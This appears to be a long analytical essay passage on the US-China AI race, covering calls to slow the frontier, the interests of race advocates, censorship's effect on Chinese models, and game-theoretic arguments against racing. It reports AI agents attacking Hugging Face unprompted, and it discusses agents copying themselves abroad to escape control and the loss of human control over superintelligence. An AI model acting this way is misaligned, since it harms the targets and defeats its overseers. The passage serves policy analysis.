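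Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also calls for a slowdown. He came to this view because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and has committed Anthropic to this. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In January he had said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four levels of agreement with China that he now envisages, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

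But he thinks democracies can slow down only so far on their own. If American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese ones will pull ahead, so he also wants to keep the lead "as large as possible".

### What the advocates stand to gain

All these authors had money or influence at stake. Schmidt invested in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund focused on AGI. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, and the measures in its paper would limit their computing power, protect its models from copying and promote American AI abroad. Its representative, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that access to chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. According to The New Indian Express, Anthropic is preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at more than two trillion dollars.

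The argument is useful to other companies too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". The Pentagon was already a growing customer, with its budget request for AI rising from roughly 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024.

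AI and chip companies have different commercial interests. Nvidia loses sales when Washington blocks chip exports, and a slowdown would cost Anthropic money. Companies also compromise on their principles. *Wired* reported in 2025 that Amodei had told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. The case for a lead may still be right, but the parts that suit its advocates, such as the assumption that American companies are the careful ones, deserve close scrutiny.

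### Whose lead would be worse

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI "that US companies are carefully preventing". Anthropic's paper gives some evidence for this. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models.

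Those figures concern disclosure and misuse. They are weaker evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If an AI system escapes human control, its developer's nationality will matter very little. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark thinks the entente would harm American security whatever one's view of China, because a country gains nothing by being first to build something it cannot control.

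If people do keep control of AI, Amodei's other claim becomes the important one. He thinks that a China ahead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but he thinks Amodei's argument skips steps. The country with the best model may have fewer robots, factories and trained soldiers than its rival, and a high benchmark score does not mean it can build drones. A lead would matter if it created a specific gap, such as a cyber attack that the other side could neither detect nor repair.

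Anthropic gives its Mythos Preview model as an example. The model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built it first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone there had repaired the flaws. Firefox's developers, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The example makes a good case against being behind in cyber defence, but it does not show that a country needs to be two years ahead in everything.

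The danger of a Chinese lead also depends on where people live. People in Taiwan have a great deal to fear from it, and Americans have some reason to fear it too. A dissident in Shanghai lives under the same government whichever country leads. For people elsewhere, the best reason to prefer an American lead is that voters and courts can correct what an American government does with it. This is a strong reason, but it holds only as long as AI doesn't take away their ability to do so.

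### Spending a lead on safety

Anthropic argues in its paper that close competition makes everyone less careful, since companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. This agrees with the race models in which a small lead is more dangerous than a large one. But a country that slows down to be more careful reduces its lead. If the United States is seven months ahead and delays its work by six months, it ends up one month ahead, in the kind of close race that Anthropic warns against.

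Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is always further. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposes slowing down because the United States must protect its lead, and that he said "whoever wins AI wins". His position supports Qian's conclusion, because a president who believes that will not give up any part of a lead, however long it is.

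A good reply to the arithmetic is that China's speed depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models, published ideas and methods that others have already tested. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would start learning from it about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing or on automated AI research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

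Estimates of computing power support the same conclusion. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates ten times as much, equates that with one or two years of progress, and judges the cost of safety rules too small to decide the race. That lead is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind China would be if it could not follow the US, so today's gap may be smaller mostly because China can.

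These estimates suggest that democracies could slow down modestly without losing their lead. But the slowdown that uses up the least of the lead, delaying public releases, also does the least for safety. Companies that delay a release can keep building stronger models internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a developer's own test, not a public product. A slowdown that also covered internal models would use up more of the lead.

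A large lead could also provoke the other side. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Amodei, by contrast, worries most about evenly matched powers. Both could be right, because a large lead may be dangerous only while one side is gaining it.

An article in The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader in AI pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its chip supply does not end it. If that is correct, telling Beijing what went wrong in American laboratories may do more for safety than another year's lead. According to the article, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on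 sharing such information.

### The same tools at home

Democracies that follow this policy will build many of the tools they fear in Chinese hands. Amodei argues that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons and AI systems that plan strategy harder to judge, because democracies may need them. He asks for oversight so that a handful of people cannot run a drone army alone.

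American law does not fully enforce even the clearer parts of this rule. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to all of them, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out each speaker's loyalties. He supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

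The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic has a Pentagon contract worth up to 200 million dollars and supplies Claude to classified networks through partners such as Palantir. American immigration officers use Palantir's software to track down migrants. This breaks none of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's rules, but the article suggests that the company's products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

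In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to stop its agencies from using the company's technology. The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026) reports that a court blocked the ban in March, after Anthropic argued that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. A Chinese company could hardly have refused its government and then won in court, so the dispute supports the claim that democracies have better safeguards. But the obstacle to those uses was one company's contract terms, and another supplier could accept different ones. The laws Wright recommended in 2018 would bind every supplier, and a country can pass them whether or not it leads in AI.

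## The view that political control holds authoritarian states back

Wright and Amodei assume, as Harari did in 2018, that AI will do roughly what authoritarian governments want. Some political scientists doubt this. They argue that the methods that keep a regime safe at home also make AI less useful to it, because repression corrupts the data that AI learns from and censors who fear forbidden answers have a reason to slow chatbots down. A legal scholar adds that AI agents could weaken a regime because nobody can threaten them. If these arguments are right, the trade-off between control and power will get worse as AI spreads, and an authoritarian state could fall behind even without a foreign ban on chips.

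### The dictator's information problem

Every government needs to know whether its policies work and whether people are angry. Democratic governments find out from elections, newspapers and opposition parties. In an authoritarian state, people who complain may lose their jobs or their freedom, so many keep quiet, and officials whose promotion depends on good figures falsify their reports. Repression therefore leaves the ruler knowing less, which is called the dictator's information problem. Rulers have long tried to get round it with petitions and with opinion polls whose results only officials see.

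Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning will make the problem worse. They were answering Harari's claim that computers would turn concentrated information into a dictator's advantage, and they used examples from China. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use the system. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a "SARS-like" infection, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings were over. Xi credited the success of his campaign against rural poverty partly to big data and AI, but some officials had moved poor villagers into city flats to improve the statistics, and the villagers then became poor again.

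A government can check some reports against measurements that are harder to fake, such as electricity use or satellite images, but these don't show whether villagers are resentful.

Software can also add errors. Suppose police train a program on arrest records to find likely dissidents. It flags the groups they already arrest most often, so they watch those groups more closely and make more arrests. The program is then retrained on the new arrests, which seem to confirm its prediction. Farrell and colleagues accept that the same loop occurs in democracies, but they think people there have some chance of getting it corrected. In an authoritarian state, they think, the officials and the software share the same biases, and nobody tells the ruler about the error.

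Democracies correct such errors, but often slowly. Dutch tax officials using risk-scoring software wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud for years before journalists and members of parliament exposed the false accusations. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021, which China's government would be unlikely to do in a similar case.

The essay offered examples and reasoning but no systematic test. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, described its arguments as "plausibility claims".

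### A worked example

The data can mislead, as in a hypothetical town of 1,000 people where either 200 or 400 oppose the ruler and the police can count only those who say so.

| Share of opponents who hide their views | Visible opponents, if 200 people oppose the ruler | Visible opponents, if 400 people oppose the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 400 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 |
| 95% | 10 | 20 |

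At first the ruler has 200 opponents, but 80 percent of them hide their opposition, so the police count only 40. He then tightens repression, which angers people and raises the number of opponents to 400. It also frightens them, so 95 percent now hide their opposition and the police count only 20. Because the police count has halved even though opposition has doubled, a model trained on the police data will recommend more repression.

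A ruler who sees 20 opponents in a town can't tell how many there are in total without knowing what share hide their views. If 95 percent hide, the town has 400 opponents, and if 80 percent hide, it has 100. That share is hard to learn because repression changes it, and people who hide their views will not tell a pollster that they are hiding them. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because in a city of a million people the police would see 20,000 opponents and still not know how many more were hiding.

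Censors have a related difficulty, because their software may work poorly in a crisis, when the ruler most needs it. Suppose a crisis makes people bolder, so that only 20 percent of the 400 opponents still hide and the other 320 each write a critical post. The 20 who were already speaking write much as before, and the software catches 90 percent of their posts. The other 300 write things that rarely appeared in earlier posts, and the software catches 30 percent of those. In total, it removes 108 of the 320 posts, about a third.

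### Yang's experiment

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, has tested whether censorship software fails in this way. He first called the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" and later the "authoritarian data problem". According to Farrell, Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that an unnamed Chinese social media company used.

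Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censors less accurately where there has been more repression, and that it does especially badly in political crises. Adding more censored Chinese posts to the training data hardly helped, but adding uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users made the AI more accurate.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) doubts that foreign posts can solve the censors' problem. Law, a democracy activist and former legislator from Hong Kong, notes that people inside China write in puns and coded phrases that are much rarer on foreign networks. He advises Chinese users of those networks to write plainly so they do not give the censors examples. He also reports that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

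But censorship that combines software and human reviewers can react quickly. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. One WeChat user said he sent a colleague a joke about it that never arrived.

Yang's study is the best evidence for the information problem in AI, but it measures how well censors find sensitive posts, not whether leaders misjudge the public mood or whether their country becomes weaker as a result. It is also mostly about threats from below. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, notes that rulers also need credible information about what elites intend, and elites who are planning a coup will not reveal it in Weibo posts.

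Newer AI may also change the result. In Yang's experiment, the right kind of data improved accuracy significantly, although he argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough. Current language models were trained on enormous amounts of uncensored text, so they might recognize a pun that older software would miss.

### How rulers live with bad information

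The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without free elections or a free press, so a regime can evidently survive without much of the information they provide. The party copes partly by censoring selectively. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, a 2021 paper on authoritarian control and innovation, describes Chinese censors as targeting posts that could lead to collective action against the government. Ordinary complaints can stay online, where officials can read them. Farrell and colleagues expect this tolerance to shrink because Beijing increasingly wants to show social harmony and shield senior officials from criticism.

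Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, examine the classic claim that repression makes a ruler less secure by hiding discontent from him. They note that in a sufficiently repressive regime, the ruler's opponents are also unsure how popular he is. In the town with 400 opponents, each of them sees only 20 people who agree and may decide that protest is hopeless. Their silence misleads the ruler, but it also protects him until some event shows them how many they are.

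PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that China's 2022 protest movement against lockdowns grew over months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to look for. The government learned of the discontent late, at considerable cost to the economy, but it soon dropped its lockdown policy and stayed in power.

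Rulers must also decide how readily their software should flag posts as dangerous. If one post in a thousand is dangerous, a program that judges 99 percent of posts correctly will find 9,900 of the 10,000 dangerous posts in a batch of 10 million, but it will also flag 99,900 harmless ones. Raising the threshold for flagging a post reduces false alarms but lets more real threats through. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think this trade-off leads to "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control around sensitive moments, provoke a backlash and then abruptly loosen it. Their example is the sudden end of the lockdowns.

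Law cites an estimate from a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, about 12 percent more than its official military budget. This would be the most direct cost of political control to state power, but the figure covers public security in general, some of which any country has to pay for, and the institute is in a country that China threatens. Nobody knows yet whether AI has reduced this spending.

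Bad advice may harm a state far more than censorship does. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* uses an economic model of dictatorship to explain how a rational ruler can end up in an information bubble. Repression makes him safer for now, but it also means he has more to lose if he falls from power. He therefore chooses advisers for loyalty rather than competence. With less competent advisers he makes worse decisions, and a disastrous war becomes more likely.

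AI might help such a ruler, since a program has no career to protect and could provide information that his generals withhold. But the people who build and adjust the program have careers of their own, and a company that sold the Kremlin a system with pessimistic assessments might soon lose the contract. Whether AI reduces the ruler's isolation from unwelcome information or deepens it would then depend on whether he lets anyone train it to produce answers that contradict him.

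### Agents that nobody can threaten

An AI agent that fears nothing could be dangerous to an authoritarian regime, even though a fearless adviser might be useful. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that states guide behaviour by threatening people with punishment, and that authoritarian states are especially practised at it. They can watch a suspect, charge him with sedition and imprison him. An AI agent has no body to imprison and nothing it is afraid of losing, and it might copy itself to computers in another country. Veitch adds that a regime cannot count on the agent's loyalty either, because a model can produce patriotic sentences without being willing to sacrifice anything.

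He also expects economic trouble. Unelected governments often justify their rule by economic growth. If AI brings growth by replacing workers, these governments will have more unemployed and angry citizens to manage and will depend on software they cannot discipline.

Governments have always controlled machines by means other than fear. They can retrain an AI system, restrict its access, or cut off its electricity, and they can threaten the engineers who run it. These methods work as long as AI remains under human control. Amodei fears that AI will carry out orders that soldiers would refuse, and he and Veitch both start from the fact that AI lacks the feelings that make people obey or rebel. A ruler who relies on AI gains enforcers without a conscience if people can reliably direct and stop it, but otherwise he has given power to something he cannot punish.

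Veitch thinks democracies are just as helpless, so his argument does not show that authoritarian states will lose ground to them. Concentrated power might make a dictatorship more vulnerable, since an AI system that misled the dictator could mislead the whole government. But it might also let the dictator shut the system down without waiting for a court. No AI agent is known to have turned against an authoritarian regime.

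### The forecast that censorship would stifle Chinese models

Chatbots are a more familiar worry for censors. A search engine returns much the same results to everyone who types the same words, and CEPA's *Watch Out Russia and China, AI Is a Threat* describes these results as easy for authoritarian governments to block. A language model writes a new answer each time, and a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, mentions a *Wall Street Journal* editorial titled "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism".

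One forecast from the spring of 2023 concluded that China and the United States were not in a race to AGI at all. It argued that nobody could guarantee that a language model would never produce a particular statement, so any powerful Chinese model would sooner or later produce a forbidden one, for instance about the Tiananmen killings. A single such statement would ruin the model's developer. Chinese companies would therefore keep their models weak, or one would release a strong model that caused a scandal, and the government would shut it down. The party would prefer narrow systems for surveillance and censorship. The forecast also relied on a shortage of chips.

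At the time this seemed reasonable. Baidu had just presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, using pre-recorded video clips. Some early users thought it slightly worse than GPT-3, an American model that was almost three years old. Draft Chinese rules that April required a standard of truth and accuracy that no developer could meet.

Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which the Carnegie Endowment considers comparable to the most advanced American models of the time. The government treated the model as something to guard and did not shut DeepSeek down. Provincial officials reportedly began to screen its investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets.

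The CAC also let many other services through. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI services that filed with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The rules took effect only in mid-August 2023, so the monthly rate rose less sharply, from about 14 filings to about 20. The counts show that the regulator was not trying to keep chatbots off the market, but they don't show how good the services were, how many used the same underlying model, or how many companies delayed a product or gave up.

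The forecast was right that nobody can make a language model perfectly obedient, but it wrongly assumed that the party would insist on perfection. CAC inspectors look for a high rate of acceptable answers to sensitive questions, so a model can pass despite an occasional unacceptable one. Developers can also make the service more obedient without changing the model by adding a separate filter. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it begin to answer questions about Tiananmen and then delete what it had written.

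### Whether censorship makes models less capable

Censorship could still have slowed the development of Chinese models without stopping it. It might remove useful text from the training data, teach models to refuse harmless questions, or take up engineers' time with compliance tests.

Censorship's effect on training data is easy to show in older systems. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia shaped by Chinese censorship, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which Beijing regularly blocks. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom and collective action.

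But this is evidence of political slant, and a distorted representation of democracy doesn't necessarily make a model worse at unrelated tasks such as algebra. As Qian pointed out, Chinese and American companies train on largely the same internet text, so some of the slant may reach American models too. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang warns that censorship and propaganda can influence AI built in democracies.

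A rough test of whether censorship makes a model less capable came in February 2025, when Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that Chinese censors restrict. Perplexity reported that the new version, R1 1776, answered them and did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. If refusing political questions had seriously damaged the model's reasoning, removing the refusals might have improved it. But Perplexity was reporting on its own model, and the test does not measure any loss of ability caused by text that DeepSeek never used or months that its engineers spent on compliance.

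Censorship may hinder people as well as AI models. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* argues that censorship always has an economic cost because it makes information harder to get. A Chinese researcher who has to work around blocked foreign websites loses time every week, and model benchmarks don't measure that loss.

### Chips, capital and the gap with American models

Political control may not explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models, and even the size of that gap is uncertain. Two well-known figures measure something else. Epoch AI, a research group, compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and both countries have some of each. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months covers only cyber tasks. ChinaTalk does compare the two countries, and estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but that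 is one publication's judgement.

The American advantage in computing power could explain a gap of that size by itself. But Astral Codex Ten estimates that advantage at one or two years of progress, a range so wide that censorship could also be causing several months of delay without being detected.

Capital is harder to separate from politics. The Carnegie Endowment reports that venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly 50 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2025. It attributes investors' caution to slow growth, geopolitical uncertainty and regulatory scrutiny. Investors had reason to worry about scrutiny after the government's earlier crackdown on technology companies. Training chatbots to avoid Tiananmen may therefore do China's AI industry very little harm, while the government's power to humble any company that grows too strong does much more. If so, political control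 does hold Chinese AI back, but mainly by discouraging investment rather than through censorship, as the 2023 forecast had expected.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether censorship makes Chinese models less capable by comparing them with American ones across subjects. If it does, the Chinese models should trail most in subjects close to politics, such as modern history, law and current affairs, and much less in mathematics and programming. A chip shortage would hold them back in mathematics and programming too, especially in tasks that take a lot of computing. If censorship only changes answers to forbidden questions, Chinese models should do as well as similarly trained American ones on uncontroversial questions about history and law.

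The best experiment would be for one developer to train the same model twice with the same chips and budget, once with the political requirements and once without. A Chinese company is unlikely to publish the results. When a company releases versions of an open model from before and after training it to refuse, outsiders can compare them, but the comparison leaves out any effect of filtering the original data.

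Testing the information problem would take different evidence. Researchers could repeat Yang's experiment with current language models to see whether their accuracy still falls in a crisis. To show that bad data had weakened a state, historians would need the reports that reached its leaders and records of the decisions that followed, but authoritarian governments rarely open those files. East Germany's secret police records became available only after the state collapsed.

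## The view that the race is overstated and can be restrained

Most of the writers discussed so far treat the AI race as a fact and disagree about who will win it or what harm it will do. Others accept that the United States and China compete, but doubt that the race exists in the form its advocates describe and think governments could restrain whatever race there is. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real and its risks genuine. He questions the stronger belief behind American policy that the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage, and that the only rational course is therefore to go as fast as possible and keep chips from Beijing.

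### Talking a race into existence

When Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, people had begun to describe AI as a race between countries. The description was partly accurate, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that talk of a race carried its own risks, in addition to the risk that an actual race would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety.

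Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, writing that the story of a US-China race for dominance had started as "a fiction" and in important ways still was one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argued that a race requires both sides to be trying to win, and he found the strong version of the story almost only in the West. In his view, the race to AGI that did exist was mainly between American companies. In an early use of the race story described by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

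A false claim that China is racing the United States on AI could become true in a few steps. American officials who believe it restrict China's access to chips and drop rules that slow their own companies. This strengthens the case of officials in Beijing who want self-sufficiency in chips and weakens the case of those who want safety rules. China then spends more on AI, and the Americans take the spending as proof that it was racing all along.

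Some of the harm that critics expect from race rhetoric has happened. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls become more aggressive and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly around Taiwan. But the controls cause most of that effect, and China would have resented them whatever Washington had said about a race.

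The Cold War offers a precedent for overstating a race. Around 1960 many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the Americans did. The mistaken belief came before this build-up, but it is harder to show that it was the cause, because Moscow might have built its missiles anyway, particularly after it had to back down over Cuba in 1962.

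China's history suggests that its leaders respond more to American capabilities than to American rhetoric. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin, a China scholar at Yale, lists several shocks that together pushed China towards technological independence. The Gulf War of 1991 showed Chinese officers that they were decades behind, a captured American spy plane in 2001 revealed how much the United States could intercept, and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed the scale of its surveillance. By 2018 Xi was calling AI a strategic lever in global competition, some years before AGI became a common topic in Washington. The historian Niall Ferguson, in a working paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), has no doubt that the superpowers are racing, and calls both their race and the one between companies "barely controlled".

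People who blame race talk can reply that it influences how a government responds to a rival's progress. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it proved that President Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's order on AI safety. Washington could instead have treated the release as a reason to talk to Beijing. A year earlier, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though nobody knows how much that warning influenced him.

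These American effects are much easier to document than any effect on Beijing. Several critics of racing deny that the prophecy has been self-fulfilling so far. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote that the rhetoric had shifted towards a race but that they did not think one was under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still find that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, years of American race talk have not been enough to make China race. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid a race, but it also weakens the claim that talk alone can start one.

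### The Manhattan Trap

A second argument accepts almost everything that advocates of racing believe but concludes that states should not race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two premises, and without both of them nobody would have an urgent reason to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power without fear of retaliation. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

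Now suppose that the United States starts such a project. China can expect to be at its mercy once the project succeeds, so it has a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories first, perhaps by cyber attack or with conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But in that case it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
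- The project stays secret. This is unlikely, because it would use enormous amounts of power, equipment and skilled labour.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. That requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

Spying does not solve the problem, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

If the project survives, its developers may lose control of the system they build. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely that is. They point out that a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. They also think that only very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would notice slow progress and either catch up or intervene. Fast progress also leaves engineers less time to work out how to control each new system.

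Even winning the race would be dangerous for a democracy. The few people in charge of the AI system, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and other citizens as the country had over foreign armies. If the government had rushed the project and kept it secret, it would also have escaped public scrutiny. An American effort to prevent an authoritarian world might therefore give those few people unlimited political control in the United States.

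Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is not a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, which are higher for better outcomes:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A state that holds back gets | 10 | 0 |
| A state that races gets | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one ninth, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect.

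That result depends on assigning a value of 2 to racing alone and winning. If a government values winning that way at 9, it needs to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it values winning at 11, it will race even when certain that the rival is holding back, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much winning would be worth after accounting for the dangers.

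Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could reasonably decide to race. The government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers equally disastrous, so racing looks safer. But if the project also has a 15 percent chance of provoking a catastrophic attack, the total risk from racing rises to 23.5 percent, and holding back becomes safer. Nobody can estimate any of these percentages well, so two careful governments could reach opposite decisions.

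Tegmark argues against Amodei's entente that winning is worthless if nobody can control AGI. His objection points to a solution that requires less trust between governments. To protect its citizens, a government that believed him would forbid its own companies to build AGI, just as it forbids untested drugs, and would not need a promise from Beijing first. Tegmark wants governments to encourage AI tools for particular purposes instead. The weakness is that each government has to be convinced that AGI cannot be controlled yet, and a company that expects to solve the problem next year will tell it otherwise.

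### Two doubts about the trap

Many specialists doubt that governments could check compliance with an agreement. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collectively argue that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, because the same model can be used by both a hospital and an army, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which use it had would learn military secrets. But they think a superintelligence project would be easier to check, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on its product yet.

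Supporters of using satellites to detect superintelligence projects concede that more efficient algorithms, or methods for training one model across many small sites, could defeat this approach. Satellite photographs also do not show whether anyone inside a very large data centre is working on superintelligence, because companies build these centres to serve paying customers as well as to train new models.

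Other critics doubt that leading in AI would give a state a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others expect spies to erase any lead. If so, a rival has much less reason to attack, and the case for the trap is much weaker. That could make racing more attractive. *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* notes that people who expect only gradual economic and military gains may see even more reason to race.

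Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis, and AI makes such mistakes likely because nobody can count it the way they count missiles. Gradual gains also give rivals time to catch up, which makes a short lead less valuable. A government that gives up on decisive advantage therefore loses its main reason for urgency as well as its main reason for fear.

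War games provide some evidence for the trap. Katzke and Futerman cite a series in which the countries behind regularly turned to military conflict. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one in Paris, where the American team cut off all chip exports to China and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. But a moderator's odds reflect the beliefs of whoever designed the game. Outside the games, the United States has restricted advanced chips since October 2022, and American companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, yet China has not attacked their data centres. Either its leaders do not expect a decisive advantage, or they believe they can keep up, or they think an attack would be worse than losing.

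### Diffusion or AGI

If AI's benefits arrive gradually, a country's strength may depend more on using AI widely than on having the best model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues this from history in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits American firms' use of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and the colleges that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. Such technologies take decades to make a whole economy more productive, so a lead of a year or two matters little.

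AI might break this pattern because, unlike any earlier technology, it could help people adopt it. A capable AI system might, for example, rewrite a company's software and train its staff. If diffusion took two years instead of forty, a one-year lead would be worth much more.

Many observers think that Chinese policy follows something like Ding's view. Transformer notes that the AI Plus programme never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The NDRC, the economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI also sounds more modest than the English one, because *tongyong* suggests general use. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is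 imminent.

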